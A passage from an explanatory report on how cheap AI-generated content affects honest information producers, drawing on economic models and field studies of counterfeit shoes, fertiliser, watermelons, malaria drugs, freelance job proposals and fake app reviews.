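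The model also allows a complete collapse. Information goes out of date, and producers need existing knowledge to create more. If the stock of true information falls below a threshold, new items cost more to produce than they can earn, and production dwindles to nothing. A temporary shock can therefore do permanent damage, as in the bridge example. Cheaper lies or fewer informed readers can also make the healthy outcome impossible. The threshold comes from the authors' assumptions about how the value and cost of information change with its supply, which they chose for illustration rather than estimated from data.

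### What the model says about AI

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet are most confident that AI makes lies cheaper relative to the truth. AI could raise or lower the share of informed readers, because it helps liars disguise their work and helps readers check it. They call this the "drone war effect" and presume that liars are winning. The tests of human judgment described earlier give this view some support, but the model counts readers as informed if they can recognise a lie by any means. Readers who can't spot a fake by looking can still be informed if they rely on a publisher's record.

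AI can also harm honest producers when nobody is lying. If a chatbot answers a question using a newspaper's report, the newspaper may lose the visit that would have paid for the report. Pearce's *Who really pays to produce information?* describes Aengus Bridgman and Taylor Owen's study of Canadian news. When the researchers asked four AI models with web access about specific recent articles, the answers covered enough of the reporting to replace the original in 54% to 81% of cases. Only 1% to 16% of responses named the outlet in their text.

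In the model, lost visits always reduce the production of true information. AI also spreads information more efficiently, which can raise production by reducing the cost of research, or lower it because news that reaches everyone at once is worth less to whoever found it. Sanford Grossman and Stiglitz described a similar paradox in financial markets in 1980. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay to collect it.

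More accurate AI could further reduce visits to publishers' sites. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that chatbots' mistakes protect publishers, because users still need to check the original source. In Chan (2026), *AI and the Collapse of the www*, the open web can fail to sustain itself even with truthful content, accurate answers and rational users. Labels or detectors that exposed every lie would not prevent this kind of collapse, because lost income causes it.

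### Reputation, subscriptions and other omissions

Producers in the model lose nothing in the future by lying today. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say in a footnote that adding reputation might be an important extension, and they cite field evidence that concern about AI misinformation increases demand for the most trusted news sources. With 40% of readers informed, a lie earns 0.6 and costs 0.1 to make, so it stops being profitable if it also loses the producer future visits worth more than 0.5. This penalty deters lying only if readers eventually discover the lie and the producer has a reputation worth protecting. An anonymous account posting about a distant war may meet neither condition.

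The paper also leaves out subscriptions, noting broad agreement on the limits of that business model. A subscriber pays for an outlet's work over months, which gives the outlet a stronger reason to protect its record than a single click does. The paper's model also assumes that no two producers report the same thing, so readers cannot compare accounts. All three omissions probably make the model too pessimistic about established news outlets, but they matter less for one-off posts by strangers.

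The economist Wei Li raises other problems in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"* (2025). She proposes replacing the two extreme groups of readers with a chance of detection that depends on how good the lie is. She would also let readers decide whether becoming informed is worth it, and let liars target the people most likely to believe them, including some who would normally count as informed. Targeting would make the problem worse, because lies aimed only at susceptible people avoid the readers who would reject them. Li also says that without realistic numbers the reader is "left unsure how large the effects might be".

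In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) model readers who see an imperfect sign of quality and can choose to spend resources to learn the truth. Checking also helps other readers, but whoever checks bears the whole burden, so too few people do it. In this model, cheaper AI increases the supply of poor content and leaves society worse off. That conclusion assumes that AI can replace people in producing poor content but can only assist them in producing good content. It would be weaker if AI could do much of the investigation and checking itself.

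Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet have since developed their argument in an essay, *Information in the Age of AI*, dated December 2025 on Columbia Business School's *Joseph E. Stiglitz* page. They restated it in a newspaper article, *AI and the Future of Humanity’s Knowledge* (2026), and added that AI systems depend on human reporting, so AI answers will get worse if cheap lies and lost income damage that reporting. They believe that AI is already good enough to undermine journalists' income but not yet to replace their investigations.

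The two economists differ somewhat on where this is heading. In *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, an Ethosfera interview about the essay, Stiglitz places today's society in the mixed state, with "lots of good information, but also a lot of garbage". Ventura-Bolet worries that it is moving towards a state with only lies. In the 2025 model, the share of lies approaches 100% only as lies become almost free to produce or almost no readers can recognise them. Neither economist measures how close either condition is, and their 2025 paper lists both quantities among those researchers still need to measure.

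## What happened to honest sellers when counterfeits entered real markets?

Economists have measured how fake and substandard goods affect honest sellers in several real markets. These markets resemble testimony only when the fakes fool buyers, and often they don't. *Pricing and Marketing Impacts of Entry by Counterfeiters and Imitators* (Qian, 2006) distinguishes shoppers who mistake a counterfeit for the real thing from shoppers who know it is fake but still get, for example, cheap shoes with a famous name on them and hope to fool their friends.

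Counterfeits can even help a brand when buyers know they are fake. *Counterfeiters* (Qian 2011) cites research by Gosline in which more than 40% of people who had bought counterfeit handbags eventually bought the real ones.

### Branded shoes in China

Around 1995, after accidents that included gas explosions and food poisonings, China's product quality agency moved its inspectors to more dangerous industries. Footwear's share of the agency's resources fell from about 11% to 2%, and counterfeiters soon entered the shoe market. The typical shoe brand had faced no known counterfeits before the change, but afterwards the average per brand was 857,100 fake pairs a year.

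The accidents had nothing to do with shoes, so they created a natural experiment. Qian collected records from 31 brands for 1993 to 2004. Brands on poor terms with the agency found it harder to get fakes removed and so attracted more of them. Qian measured each brand's relationship with the agency by how long the brand had waited for a quality certificate, and used the differences to estimate how counterfeits affected sales.

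Sales of the brands' most expensive shoes, which averaged about $43 a pair, rose by 63%. Sales of their cheapest, at about $17, fell by 53%. Sales of mid-priced shoes did not change significantly. Qian's explanation is that fakes made a brand better known but also took some of its customers. Counterfeiters used poor materials whether they were copying expensive or cheap shoes, so their products competed mostly with the cheap ones. The gains were largest for fashionable shoes, for shoes aimed at young people and for the expensive shoes of brands that were not yet well known.

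These estimates assume that a brand's relations with officials affected its sales only through counterfeiting. Qian found almost no link between those relations and a brand's size, sales or costs, which supports the assumption, though 31 brands is a small sample. Counterfeits explain only about 29% of the growth in the value of high-end sales over the period. Sales records can't show how many buyers of fakes were fooled, but some fakes cost a quarter of the real price, so many buyers probably knew they were buying fakes.

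Under the lemons argument, buyers who can't tell real from fake should pay less for both. But the brands' prices rose, on average two years after fakes of their shoes appeared. According to Qian, the brands had made better shoes, and at first they also charged more to signal that the shoes were genuine. They opened licensed shops and sent their own staff to look for counterfeits, and both measures reduced sales of fakes.

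Qian, Gong and Chen, in *Untangling Searchable and Experiential Quality Responses to Counterfeits*, distinguish quality that shoppers can check before buying from quality that shows only in use. They found that brands responded to counterfeits by improving the first kind but not the second. That makes sense for shoes, because a better-looking shoe costs more to counterfeit. But better presentation is little help to an honest reviewer or witness, because generative AI can imitate polished text or a sharp picture for almost nothing.

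In the theory of Qian, Gong and Chen, counterfeiters can profit by passing as the real brand only while buyers think fakes are rare. Too many fakes destroy the trust that made them profitable, so counterfeiting partly limits itself. In 1998 about 10% of the shoes Chinese inspectors sampled were fake, so most of that trust was still justified. The same limit applies to liars who want to be believed, but it stops them much later because a fake post costs far less to make than a fake shoe.

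An established newspaper resembles the shoe brands. It has a name worth copying, its own site where readers can be sure of the source, and money to pursue imitators. A stranger who posts a video of an accident has none of these and is more like someone selling unbranded goods.

### Fertiliser and watermelons without a brand

Shops in rural Uganda sell most fertiliser under its generic name, often in small packets that the shopkeeper fills from a larger bag. Bold, Kaizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Lemon Technologies and Adoption*, had shoppers buy 369 samples of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, from 129 of these shops. Genuine urea is 46% nitrogen. The samples averaged 31.8%, so nearly a third of the nutrient was missing, and none reached 46%.

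The researchers also bought branded hybrid maize seed from 30 shops and grew it on test plots, where it performed like an equal mixture of genuine hybrid seed and ordinary farm seed. They estimated that a farmer who used both products as sold in shops would earn an average return of 6.5%, compared with 83.6% if both were genuine. Interest rates were 20–25%, so a farmer who borrowed to buy the shop products would typically have lost money.

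Better fertiliser didn't cost more, which suggests that farmers couldn't recognise it. They could learn little even from a harvest. On the test plots, using average shop urea instead of genuine urea reduced the maize harvest by about 0.8 tonnes per hectare, or a sixth, and bad weather can easily do as much damage. Bold and colleagues modelled a farmer who tries fertiliser on a small plot each season and draws the correct conclusions from the results. Such a farmer soon notices very weak fertiliser, but even after several seasons usually can't be confident that moderately weak fertiliser is bad.

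The samples fit this explanation. About 95% lacked between 10% and 50% of their nitrogen, and only 4% lacked more than half. The noise in the harvests also helps explain why the market had not collapsed, since some farmers get a good crop from poor fertiliser and keep buying it. Of the 312 farmers surveyed, 21% used fertiliser of some kind. The same noise would have hurt a shop selling genuine urea, because its customers would have taken too long to notice the difference and pay for it. Bold and colleagues conclude that the financial reward for building a good reputation was too small.

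The study can't show that counterfeiters drove honest sellers out, because it describes the market at only one point in time and honest sellers may never have been common. Poor storage may also have caused some of the loss. If so, the shopkeepers may not have known that their fertiliser was weak, and Akerlof's argument applies only when sellers know more than buyers.

The fertiliser market suggests that moderate falsehoods in testimony last longer than extreme ones. A review that exaggerates how good a decent restaurant is is harder to catch than one that invents a restaurant, and a real video of a fire with a few fake seconds is harder to dismiss than a wholly fake one.

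Buyers can struggle to learn who is honest even when they discover quality quickly. A watermelon's quality is clear as soon as someone cuts it open, yet *Melons as Lemons* (Bai, 2024) found much the same problem at fruit stalls in Shijiazhuang, China. Each seller offered one pile of melons at one price. Bai measured the sweetness of 300 melons from 30 stalls and found that 27% were sweet, 30% tasted plain, and the rest were in between. Sellers who sorted the melons by look, sound and feel did clearly better than chance, while shoppers did no better than chance.

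Sellers could have made money by selling the good melons separately, because households said they would pay 28% more, on average, for a better melon. But 98% of households thought no local seller was consistently better than the others. One sweet melon is weak evidence of a good seller when more than a quarter of an unsorted pile is sweet, and only 12% of households usually went back to the same stall.

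An experience good can leave the buyer almost as ignorant about the seller as a credence good does. A diner needs many meals to learn whether a reviewer is reliable, but the next online review usually comes from a different stranger.

### A sticker and a laser-cut label

Bai then tested whether a label could fix the watermelon market. The experiment ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2014, with 60 sellers in 60 separate markets. All agreed to sell a premium pile and a normal pile for the first two weeks, and chose the melons and prices themselves. Every morning, the research team put stickers reading "premium watermelon" on one group's premium melons and cut the same words into another group's with a laser. A third group got no labels.

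Anyone can print a sticker, and Chinese shoppers had seen many stickers with forged quality certificates. The machine for laser-labelling melons cost about $8,000. In an earlier survey of 300 shoppers, 78% of those asked why they would pay more for laser-labelled melons said the label was expensive and hard for sellers of poor melons to forge.

| | Sticker | Laser-cut label |
|---|---|---|
| Extra that shoppers in the earlier survey would pay | 4.5% (not significant) | 23% |
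| Sweetness of the premium pile compared with the market average | About 0.2 degrees higher (not significant) | About 0.9 degrees higher |
| Sellers' profits compared with the group without labels | No significant change | 30–40% higher |
| How much likelier a household was to buy again after one good premium melon than after one disappointing one | 4.5 percentage points | 52 percentage points |

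People can taste a difference of half a degree on the sweetness scale. In the laser group, 85% of sellers said they had looked for better melons at the wholesale market, compared with 65% of the sticker group, even though the laser group could have made a quick profit by labelling ordinary melons. Some sellers in the sticker group labelled everything except the obviously bad melons. They sold more from the premium pile but less from the normal one, and ended up no better off. Without labels, most sellers went back to a single pile as soon as the two weeks were over.

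The last row of the table suggests that suspicious buyers also learn less from good experiences. Bai used households' purchases to estimate that buyers initially gave a seller with laser labels a 24% chance of being good at picking melons, and a seller with stickers only 4%. In the model, a skilled seller's premium melon is sweet 62.5% of the time and anyone else's 30%, so one sweet melon roughly doubles the odds that the seller is skilled. On these figures, a buyer needs two sweet melons in a row to conclude that a seller with laser labels is probably skilled, and five for a seller with stickers. The median household ate one melon a week.

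An honest source on a distrusted channel has the same difficulty. One accurate report barely changes the reader's mind, so the source gets little credit for it and has less reason to be careful with the next one. Low trust can so persist even when nobody is producing more fakes.

Half the sellers in each group could also earn a weekly bonus if their premium melons passed sweetness tests. The bonus improved quality in both labelled groups. When it ended without warning after about five weeks, the laser group kept its improvement, while the sticker group lost about two-thirds of its gain, although that estimate is imprecise. Temporarily paying people to be honest may therefore have lasting effects only if buyers can recognise and reward the result.

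The laser group's success ended with the experiment. A year later, Bai's team found 57 of the 60 sellers, and none was still separating good melons from ordinary ones. At the profits the sellers had made, a laser machine would have taken nearly 12 years to pay for itself. Customers may also have thought that a supplier had labelled the melons, and so learned to trust the label rather than the seller. The company that invented the technology later sold laser-labelled melons successfully in several cities.

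The experiment also depended on buyers not knowing that sellers got the laser labels free, so shoppers still took the labels as a sign of expense. If every stall had a cheap laser, the label would presumably become as worthless as the sticker, because a visible mark keeps its value only while it is hard to forge and people believe it is.

### Why an expensive label also needs feedback

In Bai's theoretical model, a label can separate good sellers from bad ones only if it costs more than a bad seller could earn by using it but less than a good seller could.

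Suppose a sweet melon is worth 1 to a buyer and a bland one nothing. A good seller's melons are sweet 80% of the time, and sorting them costs 0.1 per period. A bad seller's are sweet 30% of the time. Buyers who trust the label will therefore pay an extra 0.5. If a single bland melon ends their trust for good, and sellers value each period's income at 95% of the income from the period before, the label is worth

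- 0.5 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.70 to the bad seller, and
- (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) = 1.67 to the good seller.

Only good sellers will use a label that costs 1. They earn more from it than bad sellers do because their melons usually pass the buyer's test, so buyers trust them for longer.

Now suppose buyers never find out whether a melon was sweet. Neither seller loses their trust, so the bad seller collects the extra 0.5 in every period, which makes the label worth 0.5/0.05 = 10 to him. The good seller still pays for sorting, so the label is worth only 0.4/0.05 = 8 to him. Any label price high enough to deter the bad seller now deters the good seller too.

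A high fee for posting would therefore not be enough to separate a real witness to a distant airstrike from someone with a fake video, because readers seldom find out whose video was real. It could even favour the liar, who may have more to gain. Something else has to make posting harder or riskier for the liar than for the witness. Someone might check a sample of posts and punish the false ones, or the mark might record something that only a camera at the scene could supply, which is the idea behind content credentials.

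An honest source has one advantage over the good melon seller, because describing what one saw can be easier than inventing something, while good melons take more work than bad ones. AI reduces this advantage by making invention easier, and the advantage disappears where honest reporting requires travel or investigation.

### An honest competitor in the medicine market

Medicine is closer to a credence good than watermelons are, yet in Uganda the arrival of an honest seller seems to have improved the medicine other shops sold. *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?* (Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied artemisinin-based drugs, the recommended treatment for the most common type of malaria in the region. Living Goods, a non-profit, and its partner BRAC recruited saleswomen to sell genuine drugs door to door at 20–30% below the local price. The researchers randomly chose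 49 of 99 villages to get a saleswoman.

About a year later, shoppers posing as a sick man's niece bought the drugs from 93 local shops. The researchers tested six pills from each shop with a scanner that compares a pill's chemical make-up with that of a genuine one. They had not tested any drugs before the saleswomen arrived, so their results compare villages that had a saleswoman with villages that didn't, rather than the same shops before and after.

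In villages without a saleswoman, 37% of the shops sold fakes, meaning any drug that failed the test, including genuine drugs that had gone bad. People could not identify them by eye. Ten surveyors examined the boxes, packs and pills, and their judgments explained only 3% of the variation in quality. Prices also did little to distinguish the fakes from good drugs.

Taking the drug doesn't reliably show whether it is genuine, because many people who treat themselves for malaria have something else. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which only 38% of adults seeking malaria treatment at drug shops had the disease. Their model simplifies the problem to two kinds of outbreak, a milder one in which patients without malaria recover without treatment and a more serious one in which they need a different medicine.

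| | Patients took a genuine drug | Patients took a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Milder outbreak | All recover | Some recover |
| More serious outbreak | Some recover | None recover |

If some of a shop's customers recover and others don't, villagers can't tell whether the shop sold fakes in a mild outbreak or genuine drugs in a serious one. A second seller who always supplies genuine drugs removes the doubt. If all of her customers recover and only some of the shop's do, the outbreak must be mild and the shop must be selling fakes. Villagers can work this out by comparing the two sets of customers, even if they don't know in advance that she is honest.

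The results broadly match the model. In villages with a saleswoman, the share of shops selling fakes was less than half that in other villages, and the shops' prices were about 16% lower. Households there were about 20% less likely to believe their nearest shop sold fakes, so they had noticed at least part of the improvement. Local shops did not sell noticeably less, and families bought about 30% more pills for each sick child they treated with these drugs.

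Only 36 of the tested shops were in villages with a saleswoman, and the survey of beliefs after her arrival covered just 26 villages. She was honest but also charged less, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In the paper's model, an ordinary profit-seeking competitor would not have improved quality as much, because villagers have nothing to compare when both shops sell fakes.

The comparison works for testimony when readers can later check the facts. Drivers who see both official notices and anonymous posts about a bridge will gradually learn how far to trust the posts. Readers following a distant war never see the outcome. They can compare a stranger's video with a newspaper's report, but only if they already trust the newspaper, whereas the villagers did not need to trust the saleswoman beforehand. An honest source of free reports also can't attract attention by charging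 less.

A shopkeeper who fears losing customers can start buying genuine drugs. The study could not establish how many shopkeepers did this and how many stopped selling malaria drugs, though its estimates are consistent with both. Fake testimony also differs from fake medicine because someone who wasn't at the scene of a shooting has no genuine footage to offer instead. A trusted competitor might persuade that person to stop posting, but it can't increase the supply of true accounts unless people who saw the event come forward.

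## What happened where writing served as proof of ability?

A job application is testimony about the applicant's own ability, and employers usually can't check it before hiring. They have long judged applicants partly by how well they write, because a careful letter took effort. AI has removed most of that effort. A large hiring site gave researchers its records of who applied, what they wrote and who got the work, so they can see in unusual detail what happened next.

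### How effort can prove ability

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explained how a difficult action can reveal something employers can't see. In the standard version of the model, education teaches nothing useful, but employers can still use it to identify able workers because less able ones find it harder. A job application can work the same way.

Suppose a client wants a website. A skilled freelancer's work would be worth $200 to the client and an unskilled one's $100, and half of the applicants are skilled. The client pays what they expect the work to be worth, so if they can't tell the two groups apart, they will pay any applicant $150.

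Now suppose applicants can tailor a written proposal to the job, and clients can see how well they have done it. Each point of tailoring costs a skilled freelancer $20 in time and effort, and an unskilled one $50 because they struggle to understand the job. Clients pay $200 to anyone who scores at least 2 points and $100 to everyone else. A skilled freelancer therefore spends $40 to earn an extra $100, while an unskilled one would spend the full $100 and gain nothing. Clients can tell the two groups apart by their proposals, even though tailoring does not improve the website.

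In Bai's melon market, a label cost good and bad sellers the same, so it could separate them only after customers had tasted the melons. A tailored proposal separates good workers from bad ones before they have done any work, because the effort of writing it differs between the two groups.

Cheaper writing doesn't necessarily destroy this signal. What matters is how the two costs compare and how high the score can go.

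| | Cost per point, skilled | Cost per point, unskilled | Lowest pass mark that separates them | Cost to the skilled of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $20 | $50 | 2 | $40 |
| AI makes writing ten times cheaper for both | $2 | $5 | 20 | $40 |
| AI helps the unskilled more | $3 | $4 | 25 | $75 |
| AI writes everything for nothing | $0 | $0 | None | – |

In the second row, clients could restore the old result by demanding ten times as much tailoring, but a small job limits how relevant a proposal can be. If the highest possible score is 10, an unskilled applicant can reach it for $50 and gain $100, so no pass mark keeps unskilled applicants out, and clients go back to paying everyone $150.

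The third row assumes no such limit. Skilled freelancers can still prove themselves, but doing so costs $75 and leaves them with $125, less than they would get if nobody could signal. They keep paying because clients would assume anyone who stopped was unskilled and pay them $100.

### Freelance jobs before and after ChatGPT

On Freelancer.com, clients post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a brief proposal. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the member's profile. Clients can't see who has used it.

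In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. They had an AI model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one addressed the job. Proposals pasted almost unchanged from a freelancer's earlier application got no credit for tailoring.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation better than another improved a freelancer's chances of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average price was about $149. Freelancers typically spent only a minute or two reading the post and replying, but the same person's proposals scored higher when they spent longer. Among the freelancers who got the job, those who had spent longer were also more likely to finish it with a five-star rating.

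By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement in a proposal was worth only $14.85. Proposals written with the site's button averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones that freelancers spent longest on tended to score lower. Scores varied more than before, and clients could still see which proposals were better, but a high score no longer predicted a five-star job.

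Clients relied less on writing and more on reputation. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth $27.96 to clients before ChatGPT and $46.24 in 2024.

### A simulated market without signals

A comparison over several years can't isolate the effect of losing the signal, because AI also changed how freelancers work and what clients need. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market, estimated it from the site's data, and simulated what would happen if clients could learn nothing about ability from proposals.

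| | Change when proposals carry no information |
|---|---|
| How often clients hire the most able fifth of freelancers | −19% |
| How often clients hire the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average pay | −5% |
| Share of jobs that end in a hire | −1.5% |
| Freelancers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Clients' total gain | Up by less than 1% |
| Total gain for both | −1% |

The simulated market still operates, but it is much worse at sorting freelancers by ability. Without proposals to judge, clients put more weight on price, and able freelancers find it harder to compete because they tend to have higher costs. Reputation and other visible facts are a poor substitute for proposals because they explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Clients lose little because lower prices make up for weaker work. Freelancers save the effort of writing proposals, which offsets part of their loss.

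The simulation can't test the final step of the lemons argument, in which good sellers leave. Its model takes the applicants for each job as given, so able freelancers who lose work keep applying. In the long run, some might move to a market that recognises their ability, and the total loss would then be larger than 1%.

The real market also continued to function. Average applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the share of jobs that ended in a hire fell by only about 3% and the completion rate by about 1%. These figures don't rule out clients choosing less able workers, because a client can accept a mediocre website and still count the job as complete.

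### Letters written without the button

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) looked more closely at the months around the button's launch. Their data covered 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, and showed which letters freelancers had produced with the button. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

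After the launch, freelancers used the button to generate about 17% of letters, and they sent more than three-quarters of those within a minute of pressing it. Tailoring improved most among people who had previously written generic letters. The link between tailoring and getting a callback (the client starting a private conversation) weakened by 52%.

Freelancers who didn't press the button also lost out. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for their letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the button. Clients seem to have recognised some of the AI letters but also become more doubtful about the rest. This is the pooling described in the lemons argument. Some of those other letters may have come from ChatGPT, though, so the loss to people who wrote their own is uncertain.

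Clients adjusted within the first month. Those who had recently hired someone on the site cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and the others cut it by just over a quarter. Readers in the earlier experiments adjusted too little as the share of bad sources rose, but these clients had money at stake and had often seen some of the old letters.

Clients relied more on work histories, as in Galdin and Silbert's data. The link between a freelancer's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in the prices freelancers asked and received. They followed the market for only about five months after the launch, on a site where reviews of past work are easy to find.

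Newcomers had no reviews, so a good letter was one of the few ways they could stand out. In Galdin and Silbert's later sample, 84% of the freelancers who applied had never won a job on the site, although they sent only 21% of the applications. First-time job seekers elsewhere also lack a track record, as does a stranger posting a first eyewitness video.

Employers can create new evidence of ability, but doing so costs money. In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests live conversations and tests for more valuable jobs. She also suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest.

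### Better letters, no more interviews

Cover letters for ordinary jobs show a similar pattern. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved applicants' letters, especially those of weaker applicants. The better letters didn't bring more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. The letters also had fewer grammatical mistakes, but their longer words made them harder to read.

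Recruiters valued good self-written letters more after learning that applicants were using language models. Honest effort can therefore gain value as AI text spreads, provided readers know who made the effort. Most employers, such as those on Freelancer.com, don't know. In SUFE Academic Newsletter's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, co-author Niccolò Zaccaria says the results are probably conservative because the applicants used the free ChatGPT 3.5.

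### Who gains most from AI help

AI help can also make ability easier to see, if it improves experts' writing more than novices'. Suppose readers score an expert's pitch at 6 and a novice's at 4. If AI adds 3 points to the expert's score and 1 to the novice's, the scores become 9 and 5, and the gap grows from 2 points to 4. If it adds 1 to the expert's and 3 to the novice's, both score 7 and readers can't use the scores to tell them apart.

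Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, turn this into a general model. A pitch's quality depends on the sender's effort, expertise and luck, plus a boost from AI that varies from person to person. The key quantity is the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if AI tends to help experts more and negative if it tends to help novices more.

Let V be the variance of expertise, N the variance of luck, B the variance of the boost and C the covariance. Effort drops out because everyone in the model chooses the same amount. Without AI, a reader can infer a share V/(V + N) of the variation in expertise from the pitches. With AI, the share is

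(V + C)² / [V × (V + B + 2C + N)].

In the authors' illustration, V and N are 1 and B is 2, and the share without AI is 50%. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, so that C is 0, the share drops to 25% because the boost acts as extra luck. If C is −0.5, it drops to 8%. AI makes readers better informed only once C exceeds about 0.62, when its extra help to experts outweighs the noise it adds. At C = 1, the share reaches 67%. In principle, a very negative covariance could also help, because readers could identify experts by their worse pitches, but the authors think this is unlikely.

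A 2023 experiment tested the model with 343 people who wrote job applications or start-up pitches. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT available. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience judged whether the writers were experts. These judges knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

Errors rose by 4% to 9% on average, depending on the measure. The evaluators found it harder to tell which writers were experts, although their average estimate of the chance that a writer was an expert stayed at 45% with ChatGPT. They gave the AI-assisted pitches slightly higher marks for quality. They also said they would pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research, though they didn't have to spend any money.

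The evaluators had little accuracy to lose. Half the writers were experts, so always answering "50%" would have given an average squared error of 0.25. The evaluators averaged 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The 4% to 9% range comes from the evaluators' uncertainty and the logarithm of their errors, which both changed more clearly.

The effect also depended on where writers came from. Among those from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped novices more than experts, and errors on the logarithmic measure rose by nearly a fifth. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more than novices, and errors fell by about a sixth. Cowgill and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups when they measured uncertainty instead. They suggest that, among writers with limited English, experts can steer ChatGPT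 because they know the terms of the field, but novices can't.

Something similar could happen with testimony. AI can help a witness who saw a great deal but speaks too little of the readers' language to describe it clearly. But it can also write a whole story for a liar who has nothing to report. AI would make readers better informed only if it improved honest accounts much more than false ones.

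### A higher bar or a shared letter

Employers and teachers can respond to AI writing by demanding better work or by looking for evidence of ability that AI can't produce. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) describes a UK university experiment in which examiners missed 94% of AI-written exam answers, which scored higher than real students' answers. From March 2026, the accountancy body ACCA moved its exams to test centres wherever they were available, citing concerns about the security of remote exams.

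Vaccari (2026) models both responses in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*. Applicants can write a letter, with or without AI, and can also provide "hard" evidence such as a supervised work trial. Employers can't see who used AI. A company sells the AI help and sets a membership fee and a per-use price to earn as much as it can.

In one possible outcome, shown in the third row of the earlier table, able applicants still prove themselves but have to produce much more. The AI company can even profit from making its product more useful to weaker applicants who never buy it, because the threat of imitation forces stronger applicants to write more impressive letters and buy more AI help to write them. Employers then judge everyone correctly, but the extra work can outweigh what the AI saves.

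The membership fee can also lead both groups to send the same letter. Suppose that writing by hand costs a skilled writer $20 a point and an unskilled one $50, as before, and that a $32 membership cuts those costs to $8 and $10. Joining saves the unskilled writer money once the letter scores above 0.8, but saves the skilled writer money only above about 2.7. Between those scores, another point costs the unskilled writer $10 and the skilled one, who still writes by hand, $20, so a slightly better letter is not evidence of skill.

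In the model, a letter scoring 0.8 costs the skilled writer $24 less than it costs the unskilled writer. A letter proves skill only if it widens this gap, which requires a score above 12 and costs the skilled writer more than $128. Being recognized as skilled would raise their pay by only $50, from $150 to $200. So both groups send a letter scoring 0.8, one by hand and the other with AI, and the employer learns nothing from it.

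A work trial separates able applicants from weaker ones on its own if it is long enough that the effort of imitating able applicants cancels out anything weaker ones could gain. A shorter trial can leave employers knowing less than if they had offered none.

In Vaccari's example, 95% of applicants are able, and the reward for being recognised as able is 1. With no trial, able applicants buy AI help to write letters that weaker ones won't match, and the employer judges everyone correctly. If a rule requires employers to offer a trial that takes weaker applicants up to 0.9 in effort, able applicants can prove most of their ability there and need less AI. The AI company then earns more by designing and pricing its product for weaker applicants. Everyone completes the full trial and sends the same letter. Weaker applicants are willing to do this because being taken for an average applicant is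 worth 0.95. The employer's average squared error rises from 0 to 0.0475, the same as if the employer had no applications to read.

Vaccari chose these numbers to prove that the reversal is possible, and an employer who foresaw it wouldn't expand the trial. The reversal also depends on one company controlling the price of AI help. If several companies offer the same technology and compete on price, membership fees fall to zero and applicants again reveal their ability. They then use more effort and computing combined than when a single company's prices lead them to reveal it.

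In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, work both builds skill and proves it. When people can buy AI output but not sell it, as with students' coursework, the least able buy it, and what people submit can still reveal everyone's ability. These purchases raise the standard others must meet, so unless AI is very cheap, the most able people work harder than they did before AI existed. Once people can also sell output and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work, and they put too little effort into building skill.

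In both models, good applicants can keep outdoing weaker ones by submitting more or better work. On Freelancer.com, no higher standard replaced the old one. By 2024, hiring rates were about the same across proposal scores, and clients looked at work histories instead. Eyewitnesses have even less room to raise the standard, because if they are honest they can report only what they saw and can't add convincing details the way someone inventing an account can.

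## Have reviews and open reporting channels lost their value?

When cover letters stopped revealing ability, clients on Freelancer.com could look at work histories instead, but someone choosing a hotel or restaurant often has little except reviews. Research on how AI has affected reviews measures three things that can change independently: how many reviews are deceptive, how good they are, and how far readers trust them.

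In some other open channels, such as a software project's inbox for security reports, someone checks each submission before acting on it. Fakes seldom fool the checkers for long, but checking takes time, and enough fakes can use up all the time the checkers have.

### Fake reviews before chatbots

Businesses were paying for fake reviews long before ChatGPT. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied 40,570 apps in China's Apple App Store and the 58 million reviews they received in the year to October 2019. Apple filtered out roughly 10% of the reviews, and the researchers classed 86% of those as manipulated, which is about one in twelve of all reviews. When the number of fake five-star reviews for an app doubled, its sales ranking improved by 11.1%, or 82 places, within a week.

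Doubling the number of fake one-star reviews also improved the app's ranking, by 9.2%. According to the researchers, readers recognised the fake complaints, which read differently from real ones, while the extra reviews made the app more visible. If visibility explains that gain, it may also explain most of the gain from fake praise, so the result doesn't prove readers believed the praise.

Fake reviews had less effect on paid apps, probably because people are more careful when spending money. The boost from fake reviews disappeared after about a month as Apple removed them, though the distortion could last for six months. Honest people were still posting reviews, since Apple left more than 50 million in place.

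### More reviews, and angrier ones

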